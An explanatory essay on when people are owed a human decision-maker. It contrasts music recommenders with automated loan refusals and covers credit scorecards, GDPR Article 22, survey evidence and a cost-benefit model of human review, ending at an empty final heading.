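# When is a human decision-maker warranted? Music recommendations, bank decisions and the cases between them

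## How a song is recommended and how a loan is decided

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, such as which song a listener hears next, whether a borrower gets a loan, or which applicants an employer interviews. Many people think a borrower who is refused a loan is entitled to a decision by a person, or at least to reasons, but almost nobody thinks a listener is entitled to have a person choose the song. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have offered several explanations of this difference, which lead to different conclusions about the cases in between, such as a closed bank account or a suspended delivery driver.

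The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a short list of examples in its older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* In one, an employer decides whom to interview entirely by the results of an online aptitude test. The ICO says this decision has a significant effect, the legal threshold for special safeguards, because it determines whether someone can be considered for the job. It puts an instant yes or no on an online loan application in the same category. It considers recommendations of new television programmes, based on what a person has watched before, unlikely to have such an effect, but gives no reason. The ICO has had the guidance under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025, though the sorting looks like common sense.

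The *decision subject* is the person a decision concerns, here the listener or the borrower. An *automated decision* is one that software reaches without a human weighing the individual case. According to the ICO, a process may still be solely automated if a person types in the data, but not if someone weighs up the result before applying it and has discretion to alter it. For example, if a clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the record before issuing a warning, the manager has made the decision. The decision is automated if software docks the worker's pay directly from productivity data. By this test, the next song and the instant loan refusal are both automated decisions.

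### The song

A recommender system is software that uses a log of user activity to rank items by a user's predicted interest. The dataset behind *Beyond the past* (2025), a study of the streaming service Deezer, holds nearly 900 million timestamped listening events from more than 4 million users over one year. Each event is a play of at least 30 seconds, the threshold the industry commonly uses for paying rights holders. The researchers kept only tracks that users had picked themselves, reasoning that a person who lets a suggested track play may not have wanted it. Services also record skips, likes and favourites.

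The software uses the log to work out which listeners and which tracks resemble each other. The earliest recommenders relied mainly on collaborative filtering, which *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026) describes as finding users with similar listening patterns and recommending what those users enjoyed. This method needs no knowledge of music, but it does badly with tracks that few people have played and tends to favour already popular tracks because there is more data about them. Content-based methods compare the tracks themselves by their sound, genre or lyrics. Commercial systems generally combine the two, as Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues explain in *Explainability in music recommender systems* (2022).

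One measure of likeness between tracks appears in *Sona Technical Report* (2026), in which engineers at the Russian service Yandex Music describe their newest recommender. For two tracks i and j, let p(i) and p(j) be the shares of listening logs that contain each track over three months, and p(i, j) the share that contain both. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

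Suppose 1% of logs contain the first track, 1% contain the second, and 0.1% contain both. If the tracks were unrelated, only 0.01% of logs would contain both, so they appear together ten times as often as expected by chance. The formula gives log 10 / log 1,000, or one third, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means the tracks never appear apart. The engineers use this measure for pairs by the same artist, and for pairs by different artists they look at which tracks the existing recommender had served together. A separate model processes the first 90 seconds of each track's audio and its title, artist and tags. The system combines all of this to give similar tracks similar codes.

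Yandex Music's older system used more than 15 programs to find candidate tracks and other models to rank them. Sona does both with one model. When a listener tells a smart speaker to play music without naming an artist or a mood, the model processes the listener's history in order, including how much of each track they heard. It generates codes for tracks that might come next, looks up the tracks with those codes, then scores and ranks them.

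A listener who dislikes a song can skip it. *MeloTune* (2026), a paper on mood and music, treats the skip as the only informative event that a standard recommender gets when a listener's mood has drifted away from the current track. Yandex Music adds the skip to the listener's history and also uses it to train its model. New model weights go live every 10 minutes, and the median time from an event to the release of a model trained on it is 45 minutes.

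The engineers tested Sona on live traffic against the older system. The number of active users, their main measure, rose by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. Most of this is evidence that people kept listening, which is not quite the same as evidence that they heard what they wanted. *Sona Technical Report* acknowledges that people mostly listen while doing something else and that familiar tracks reliably keep them listening, while the benefit of discovering new music comes later.

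### The loan

A loan applicant typically tells the lender their income, employment, existing commitments and the sum they want. A credit bureau, a company that keeps files on how people have handled earlier debts, supplies the applicant's record. Software combines the two sets of data into a credit score, which estimates how likely the applicant is to repay.

The classic way to build a score is logistic regression, which the consultancy iason, summarising an opinion of the European Central Bank (ECB), describes as transparent and long established in banking. The lender takes past loans whose outcome it knows and fits an equation in which each fact about the borrower adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds of repayment:

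log(odds of repayment) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the borrower, and each b is that fact's weight, estimated from past loans. Because the contributions are added together, the lender can rescale them into whole-number points and print them on a card. The example below uses an invented applicant and scorecard.

| Characteristic | Points available | Applicant's points |
|---|---|---|
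| Payment history | 250 | 200 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 160 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 130 | 70 |
| Income against repayments | 210 | 148 |
| Recent applications for credit | 130 | 100 |
| **Total** | **880** | **588** |

The lender refuses applicants who score below its *cut-off* of 620. The applicant is 32 points short, so the software sends a refusal.

The difference in risk that those 32 points represent depends on the scale. Suppose, again for illustration, that among borrowers who score exactly 620, 20 repay for every one who defaults, and that each additional 40 points doubles those odds. At 588 the odds are then 20 × 2^(−32/40), or about 11.5 to 1. So about 8% of borrowers with this applicant's score would default, compared with about 4.8% of those at the cut-off. The lender turns away someone who, by its own model's estimate, has a 92% chance of repaying. That can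 be sound business, since a single default may wipe out the interest from many good loans.

Real scores are less accurate than the arithmetic suggests. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Given a random borrower who defaulted and a random one who repaid, the logistic regression rated the defaulter as riskier about 73% of the time and a neural network about 79%, where chance would give 50%. The regression was better at ordering borrowers than at estimating their individual risks. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better) was 0.162. Giving every borrower the same 15.2% risk would have scored about 0.129, provided the test cases defaulted at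 the overall rate. Correct ordering is enough for applying a cut-off, but a claim like "92% likely to repay" also requires an accurate estimate of the borrower's risk.

### Where people already act

Neither process is free of people. They mostly act before the decision subject turns up.

Engineers used to decide in detail which data a music recommender should use. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* describes a recommender built for KKBOX, an Asian streaming service, from about 7 million pairs of users and songs. The designers derived new inputs from the raw data, such as the number of listening sessions per user and how long each user had been registered. This increased the number of inputs roughly tenfold, to 185, and some of the derived ones mattered a great deal. The final prediction was a weighted average of five models. Sona's engineers derived no such inputs by hand,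 but they still chose which events to log and which measure of success to optimize.

People also check the output. In *Nearest but Not Dearest* (2026), four professional curators judged a working recommender's picks for 400 tracks, with three picks per track. They gave each pick a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and coded the reason for each rejection. The developers then changed the system, and about a month later the curators reviewed the same set of tracks again. The curators were evaluating the recommender as a whole and did not choose songs for particular listeners.

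Lenders make the same sort of upstream choice, and it affects who gets a loan. Alcarva's logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, yet it approved applicants from a marginalised group at only 0.67 times the rate for everyone else. With the more accurate neural network, that ratio fell to 0.58. Giving the training cases different weights raised it to 0.85 but slightly reduced accuracy. Whoever picks the model and the weights can therefore change the outcome for thousands of applicants without reading their applications. Lowering the cut-off from 620 to 580 would also change outcomes, giving loans to the invented applicant and everyone else who scored in between.

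Loan officers tend to give individual attention to unusual cases. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) explains that lenders use the label "thin file" for people whose credit history is too sparse to assess accurately. A recent immigrant or a young adult may be a good risk that the scorecard can't identify, and a loan officer can ask for bank statements or proof of rent payments. Some lenders now also assess these applicants with models that use alternative data, but those models make mistakes too.

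### How banks use AI in lending

Published figures give only a rough idea of how often software refuses a borrower without human review. In Cambridge Judge Business School's worldwide survey, *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of industry respondents reported using AI to model credit risk. *Sztuczna inteligencja sprawdza Polaków przed kredytem. Wie więcej, niż myślisz* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, describes AI as already common in banks' credit processes. The ECB's figures look much lower. In 2025 its supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten made up about two thirds of the large banks that had reported such systems in live use, which implies around 15 out of roughly 110.

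Part of the gap probably comes from what each survey counts. The Cambridge survey covers young technology firms as well as banks, and its headline figures include pilots. The definition of AI is also a problem. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks mostly use models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and that nobody has settled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank could refuse people by scorecard, with no human involved, and truthfully report that it uses no AI. The regulator's newer draft guidance, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), says that an automated decision need not involve AI.

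The 13 banks gave broadly similar answers about who decides. AI supports a human decision on most credit, but software often decides small retail loans by itself, and human oversight increases with the size and risk of the loan. The ECB found that some banks counted someone as a "human in the loop" even if that person only explained the decision to customers who asked. Such a refusal is still an automated decision, because the person explaining it afterwards has not weighed the case.

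None of the 13 banks used generative AI for credit scoring, and none let a model keep learning once it was in use. A credit model therefore stays the same until the bank retrains it, whereas Yandex Music replaces its model's weights six times an hour. The banks reported their own practices in the summer of 2025, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample.

Practice has probably changed since then. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press report from October, describes AI tools that score business borrowers and draft the loan memos that bankers then discuss, often at banks that have not updated their rules. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK financial regulator, found that firms were using AI for specific tasks and mostly keeping humans in the loop. Mills expects that by 2030 many firms could build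 AI into almost every function, including underwriting (deciding whom to accept and on what terms). Staff would gradually move from making each decision to approving what the software has prepared, and eventually to watching results and stepping in when something goes wrong.

### Differences between the two decisions

The most obvious difference is the size of the loss. A bad song wastes a few seconds of the listener's time, or a few minutes if nobody skips it. A wrong refusal can stop the applicant from buying a car or moving house, or push them towards a more expensive loan, and the mistake may take months to correct.

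Music services and lenders also get different feedback. A music service can count a skip as a wrong guess and adjust. A lender learns which of the loans it granted went bad, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Credit modellers try to estimate these missing outcomes through "reject inference", but their estimates rest on assumptions about people whose repayment the lender never observed.

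A streaming company sells entertainment by subscription, while a bank operates under a licence and offers accounts and loans that people need for much of ordinary life. People disagree about whether this gives banks duties to the public that streaming companies don't have.

The listener and the loan applicant also have different alternatives. A listener who dislikes the recommendations can search for a song by name, put on an album or cancel the subscription. An applicant who is refused can try another lender, but that lender may well consult the same bureau file, mistakes included. The new application may also appear on the file, and the applicant has already lost 30 points on the scorecard above for recent applications.

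## Four things a person may ask for

A refused applicant who says "I want a human" could mean that a machine should never have made the decision, that they would rather a person had made it, or that a person should now review the refusal. They might only want to know why the bank refused them, in which case a good letter would be enough.

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three forms of this right: excluding machines from certain decisions, letting people choose a human decision-maker instead, and letting them appeal a machine's decision to a human. According to the paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of this right, with little public attention. A person may also ask for a fourth thing, an explanation, which software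 can often provide without human involvement.

### What the refused applicant would get

Some of the four demands cost the lender far more than others. Suppose the lender with the 620 cut-off receives 10,000 applications a month and refuses 4,000, and a loan officer needs half an hour to judge a file.

*Exclusion* is a rule that a machine may not make a given kind of decision. Under this rule, the lender would need 5,000 hours of loan officers' time a month, or about 33 full-time staff, and would probably pass some of the cost on to borrowers. Everyone would wait longer, including the 6,000 people whom the software would have accepted at once. A loan officer would decide on the applicant who scored 588, but might read the same file and refuse too. Exclusion has more support when the state makes the decision. *AI's growing due process problem* (2025) argues that current AI cannot guarantee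 due process, which in US law includes a right to understand and contest certain major decisions, and so should not make decisions that require it.

An *opt-out* lets each decision subject choose a human from the start. If 5% of applicants did so, the officers would have 500 files and 250 hours of work. Those files would probably be harder than average, because people who expect the software to refuse them have the most reason to avoid it. The choice is difficult for applicants because they must make it before they know their score. Someone who thinks their record is good has no reason to opt out, but a recent immigrant with little credit history might know that the software will misjudge them.

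Some opt-outs are also worth very little. New York City makes employers who use automated hiring tools tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but its rules do not oblige employers to provide one, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for vetting AI projects, describes a more demanding opt-out. It asks developers to establish whether people can switch to a human if they feel the system threatens their dignity.

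In *human review*, a person reconsiders an automated decision and can change it. If a tenth of the refused applicants asked for review, the officers would spend 200 hours a month on 400 files. Applicants who got the loan would not need to ask. Review can be quite basic. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer with a phone line on which a customer can ask a person to reconsider.

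What the applicant gains from a review depends on what the reviewer can find and is allowed to do. The applicant lost 50 points on payment history. If they lost those points because of someone else's missed payment, correcting the file raises their score to 638 and they get the loan. If the mistake is in the list of recent credit applications, correcting it adds at most 30 points. The resulting score of 618 is still below the cut-off, so the applicant would need a reviewer with authority to lend below it.

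A person may want human review even when the original decision-maker was human. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) quotes the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, who argue that the right should apply whenever AI assisted a decision, even if a person made the final decision. This amounts to a right of appeal, which banks and public offices offered long before they used scoring software.

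Giving the decision subject an *explanation* means telling them why the decision came out as it did. This takes almost no work with a printed scorecard. The lender's software could show an applicant that they lost 90 points for using too much of their credit limit, and the applicant could then pay down a card and try again. Explaining a more complicated model's decision takes more work, and the company may worry about giving away its methods.

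In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. But a lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, so it could not have explained the refusal properly either.

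An explanation alone does not reverse a refusal, but without one, an applicant who asks for human review has to guess which part of the decision to dispute.

### Why it matters when the human acts

If the choices people make in advance, such as where to set the cut-off, count as human involvement, the applicant has already had a human decision and has nothing left to ask for.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq examines this problem for machine learning in government. He finds human involvement in the designers' choices, in the past actions that produced the training data, and in the work of the staff who maintain the running system and moderate its output. Huq concludes that no decision is purely a machine's, at least with the technology of the time, so a right to a decision with some human element would give people only what they already have. He writes that an engineer's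 past calibration of the system is "cold comfort" to someone facing a decision now. The right adds something only if it requires a human to judge after the machine has classified the individual, or to decide without the machine.

Huq compares this with the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, is fixed in advance, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether someone was driving reasonably. The 620 cut-off works like a rule. A loan officer who asks whether this applicant can reasonably afford the loan is applying something closer to a standard, and people who want a human usually want that kind of judgement.

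The person must also exercise judgment, not just act at the right moment. Bank employees who only explain refusals to customers act after the software has classified the applicant, but they don't judge anything themselves. *The right to human decision* also warns that the line between human and AI decisions is often unclear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further.

The argument about timing clarifies the demand but doesn't show that anyone should meet it. The manager who sets the cut-off affects far more borrowers than an officer who reviews one file, so why should the officer's judgement matter more to the applicant? One possible answer is that only the officer can notice something about the applicant that nobody planned for. Huq says that without some reason, the right to a human decision is little more than an aesthetic preference, and none of the justifications he examines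 persuades him that a general right exists.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The most influential legal version of the right is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. Its earliest precursor, a French law of 1978, was much closer to exclusion. Under that law, courts appraising someone's conduct could not base their decision on automated processing that profiled the person's personality, and the same rule applied to administrative decisions.

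The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered private companies as well, and turned the rule into an individual right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Member states had to put this right into their own laws, and they did so in different ways. Italy, for example, banned courts from relying exclusively on automated processing, but for decisions by private companies it gave people only a right to object. The directive also let people ask for the logic behind a decision, although *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that the directive's preamble protected trade secrets.

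Neither law had much practical effect. Huq mentions only one German decision that touched on the directive's rule, and it held that the rule did not cover credit scoring. He also found little evidence of what the drafters were worried about, so the history does little to explain what the right is for.

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a *legal or similarly significant effect* on the person. The refused loan applicant's case meets all three, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

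Recommending the next song probably meets the first two conditions. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes analysing personal preferences and interests, which is what a music recommender does. The legal difference between a song recommendation and a loan decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the effect is significant.

Where the conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

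- the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable protection;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same three rights. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

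Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 lets people opt out of certain decisions or bans those decisions whether or not anyone objects. Its phrase "right not to be subject to" sounds like an opt-out, and Huq read it that way in 2020. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, explains that the court ruled that it is a ban. He thinks a ban protects people better, because a right they had to invoke would do least for those least able to discover the decision and object to it.

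The court also held that SCHUFA's score could itself be an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the rules would not have applied to SCHUFA, even though its score largely determined the result.

The ban's exceptions limit how much it helps the applicant who scored 588. If the lender has no valid exception, it must stop refusing people by software alone, which amounts to exclusion. If it can rely on the contract or on consent, the applicant gets human review. Huq thought companies might come to collect consent routinely. The GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation, though Article 22 does not, and separate articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved".

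Human review is also the most common form in other laws. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that 12 of 19 enacted or proposed policies on solely automated decisions explicitly included a right to human intervention after the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the UK now permits most such decisions by default, subject to safeguards of this kind.

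The EU's rule could still change. A proposed package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus would originally have weakened Article 22. An early draft compromise between member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the EU institutions still had to negotiate with each other, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026).

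### What people say they want

Wang and colleagues studied which of these protections people value, and why. They showed each of 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features: who decided, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered an explanation, an opt-out, human review after a rejection and an independent audit for bias.

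The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over the others.

| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
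| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

These job seekers valued having a human involved in the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. They valued human review and the opt-out roughly half as much. They valued the audit least, perhaps because an individual applicant cannot do anything with it. Every system in the experiment used AI, so it did not measure how much they would value excluding AI entirely.

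The researchers also tested whether people want these protections only because machines make mistakes. If so, people should value human review more when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10%. Participants valued it only 0.1 points more at the higher error rate, and the values of the opt-out and the audit changed almost as little. Wang and colleagues think people may value fair procedure partly for its own sake, for instance as a sign of respect. They acknowledge other explanations. Participants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, which left plenty of mistakes for a reviewer to correct.

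The second row of the table is odd because participants liked having AI screen applicants before a human considers them almost as much as having a human decide every case. The gap did not grow when the software made more mistakes. Yet the applicants whom the software rejects never reach a person, so their rejection is still an automated decision and would not meet Huq's timing test. Some participants may have pictured themselves among those who passed. Others may simply have liked the word "human", in which case a company could satisfy them without giving rejected applicants anything.

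The participants were making hypothetical choices and gave up nothing for the protections, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The sample came from an online research panel and does not represent all job seekers.

Studies of lending have found somewhat different results. In a loan scenario that Yurrita and colleagues tested in 2023, people valued explanations and the ability to contest a decision, but adding a human supervisor did not make the process seem fairer. Lyons and colleagues found in 2022 that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Wang and colleagues, who summarise both studies, suggest that their own result differs because they asked who decides, not who supervises. Another possible explanation is that borrowers mainly want a wrong refusal fixed quickly.

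All of this evidence concerns jobs and loans. None of these experiments also asked the same people about a trivial decision, such as which song to play next, so they cannot show how much the wish for a human grows with the stakes. The claim that hardly anyone wants a person to choose their music rests on everyday observation.

### Why wanting a human is not enough

If nearly every borrower wanted a human decision-maker, lenders would have a commercial reason to provide one, but that would not by itself show that borrowers were entitled to one. Borrowers might also prefer a loan officer of their own religion, but few people would think the bank had to provide one, however many borrowers wanted one.

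Satisfying a preference can also harm people. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human decisions, which, Huq reports, found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents had reasons to distrust the authorities, but the change left some of them with bad pipes for longer. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) thinks the law neglects this problem, since many rules restrict AI and almost none require it where it is safer or more consistent than people. She proposes a right to demand automation in such cases.

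Preferences also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for decisions by AI. If the right to a human rested only on what most people wanted, it would disappear once most people preferred AI. But if a bank refused someone a loan because of another person's missed payment, the borrower would still have as good a complaint as before.

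People may be owed something even if they don't ask for it. A person who doesn't know that software refused them won't ask for human review, and someone who badly needs a job may apply through a system they think is unfair. About 8% of Wang and colleagues' participants doubted that employers had the right to use AI to make decisions but still intended to apply to them.

A bank may reasonably give applicants something they want, such as a printed list of where they lost points, when it costs little. But showing that the bank owes an applicant a human decision or an explanation requires a reason that would hold even if few others wanted it, and that doesn't apply equally to a listener who dislikes a song.

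## How much is at stake

According to *The right to human decision*, governments that endorse a right to a human decision apply it to "important decisions", such as housing loans and court rulings. To use that standard, someone has to judge how important a decision is and explain why important decisions should be made by a human.

The *stakes* of a decision are what the decision subject could lose if the decision is wrong or unfair, and how hard that loss is to undo. Suppose a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes a customer's account. The severity of the loss depends on how much money the customer can't reach and what they need it for, and its duration depends on how soon the bank releases the money. The loss may be only partly reversible, since the customer gets the balance back but perhaps not the flat they lost by missing a deposit. It can also spread to other parts of the customer's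 life, for example if they can't pay for the train to work.

Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses a frozen account as an example of a decision that can be significant, partly because of its knock-on effects. Unlike the older guidance, the draft gives a reason for treating recommendations differently. A suggested programme may influence what someone watches next, but it usually has no comparable effect on their rights, circumstances or opportunities.

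Losing income can do lasting damage even if the money is repaid later. In 1972 a US state agency concluded from medical reports that a worker named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976), the US Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he would receive full back pay if he won later. But a worker who went through the whole process waited more than a year after the cut-off for a decision. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that the family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

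### Weighing review against its cost

In the same judgment, Justice Powell made a well-known argument for matching safeguards to stakes. He weighed three things: the private interest a decision affects, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and what the safeguard would cost the government. He thought welfare recipients had a stronger claim to a prior hearing than disabled workers, because they might have nothing to live on while they waited. He also pointed out that the money for extra hearings might come from the budget for people who deserved benefits.

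Powell's test applies to American government and not to private lenders, but the reasoning carries over, since borrowers would probably bear part of the cost of extra review. On this argument, a lender owes applicants a human only where the human would, on average, prevent losses larger than the cost of the work. Human review is then worth its cost when

p·d·L − (1 − p)·s·L − c > 0

Here p is the chance that the automated decision is wrong, and L is the loss from a wrong outcome. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong decisions and changes a share s of the right ones to wrong ones, and each review costs c. The first term is the average loss the reviewer prevents, and the second is the average loss the reviewer causes.

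*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worthwhile if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate after review, including both the mistakes a reviewer misses and the ones they introduce.

A loan refusal is wrong here if the lender would not have made it with a correct and complete file on the applicant. This definition does not depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, because lenders knowingly refuse applicants just below the cut-off, most of whom would have.

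The table applies the formula to three cases with invented numbers.

| Case | p | d | s | L | c | Net value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next song | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | €0.03 | €0.67 | −€0.66 |
| Every loan refusal | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | €3,000 | €40 | −€37 |
| Only refusals the applicant contests | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.02 | €3,000 | €40 | +€215 |

Even a reviewer who never made a mistake and needed only 30 seconds per song would not be worth paying at the loan officer's hourly rate. If every suggestion were bad, a review could still save at most three cents, which pays for little more than one second of the reviewer's time.

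For loans, the €3,000 might be the extra interest on a more expensive loan plus the cost of some months without a car. A reviewer who reads every refusal prevents an average loss of €60 per file but causes an average loss of €57 by granting loans that the lender was right to refuse. The net benefit of €3 per file is far less than the €40 cost.

High stakes alone don't justify human review, because the loss L multiplies the reviewer's mistakes as well as their corrections. With these error rates, L would have to exceed €40,000 before it was worth reviewing every refusal. If the reviewer overturned 2.5% of the right decisions instead of 2%, review would do more harm than good however large the loss. The 2% is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on how often real loan officers make this kind of mistake.

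*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports a similar pattern for software that passes uncertain cases to people. When the researchers raised the cost of a missed case tenfold, the highest price worth paying for a review rose about fivefold. Under their standard settings, review saved money only if reviewers got fewer than 18% of cases wrong.

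### Reviewing only the refusals that people contest

The two loan cases differ only in p, the chance that a refusal is wrong. With the other numbers fixed, review becomes worthwhile once p exceeds about 8%. Applicants can help to find the cases above this threshold because they know things the lender doesn't. For example, someone whose file shows another person's missed payment has better reason to ask for review than someone who really missed the payment.

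If a lender refuses 4,000 applications a month and 5% of the refusals are wrong, it makes 200 mistakes. If 400 applicants contest their refusals and a quarter of them are right, those files contain 100 of the mistakes. Reviewing the 400 files would correct 40 wrong refusals and overturn 6 correct ones, for a net gain of €86,000. Reviewing the other 3,600 would correct another 40 but overturn 70 correct ones, and the officers' time would cost €144,000. On these figures, human review on request is better than human review of every refusal.

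The same logic applies whenever reviewers are scarce. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that reviewers with time for a fixed number of cases should take the ones where review is expected to save the most. Each additional case then saves no more than the one before, and at some point further review costs more than it saves.

Figures from other fields suggest that contested decisions are often reversed. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, by the US health policy organisation KFF (2026), examines insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that were appealed in Medicare Advantage, a programme of private plans mainly for older people. They reversed 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance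 marketplace. Online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users contested, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The invented loan officer above changes only 46 of 400 decisions, or 11.5%.

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked the required documents. The two sides in Eldridge's case cited reversal rates from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of the appeals at one stage, but Powell was wary of such rates because people could submit new evidence throughout. A review that lets a patient or borrower supply a missing document is still useful to them, even if nobody made a mistake the first time.

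### People who don't ask

Review on request doesn't help the other 100 applicants whom the lender refused by mistake, because they didn't contest the decision. Many real people may be in the same position. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), a notice from a US doctors' association, reports that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, though insurers overturned 80.7% of the refusals they appealed. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that people appealed less than 1% of the claims that marketplace plans refused to pay.

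People on low incomes are especially unlikely to appeal. Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland analysed 51,299 denied claims from privately insured US adults between 2017 and 2019, as Medical Economics (2025) reported. Patients with household incomes below $50,000, and their doctors, challenged refusals less often and won less often when they did, according to UMass Amherst, where Horný works. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers also denied poorer patients' preventive-care claims more often, at a rate of 2.11% for households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% for those with at least $100,000.

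The same loss also hurts a poor person more. A €30 bank fee is 3% of a monthly income of €1,000 but only 0.6% of an income of €5,000. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage losses hurt equally. On that assumption, the fee hurts the poorer customer about five times as much. Loan refusals have a similar effect. If refused a car loan, a rich applicant can buy the car from savings, while a poor one may have to give up a job they can't reach without it. If L measures only money, reviewers who follow the formula will focus on the large loans of people who could best absorb a mistake.

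Overcoming a refusal can also be harder for a poor person. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) gives the example of two rejected students who are both advised to improve their test score, which is much easier for the one who can afford tutoring and several attempts.

One reply is to weight L by the person's circumstances, much as Powell did when he compared welfare recipients with disabled workers. That strengthens the case for helping poor applicants, but it doesn't show that a human should read every file. In the example, a reviewer who reads the uncontested refusals introduces more errors than they correct.

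A better remedy is to find likely mistakes without waiting for a complaint. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that the US health department's inspector general has suggested this may make insurers check appeals more carefully.

Software can also pick out cases for people to review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that estimates how strongly bias affected each hiring decision. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest estimates found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while reviewing a random 5% found 6% of them. A lender could use the same approach for refused applicants, including those who would never have complained. It would miss mistakes that can't be detected from the data, such as another person's missed payment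 on an applicant's record.

### Who pays, and what the sum leaves out

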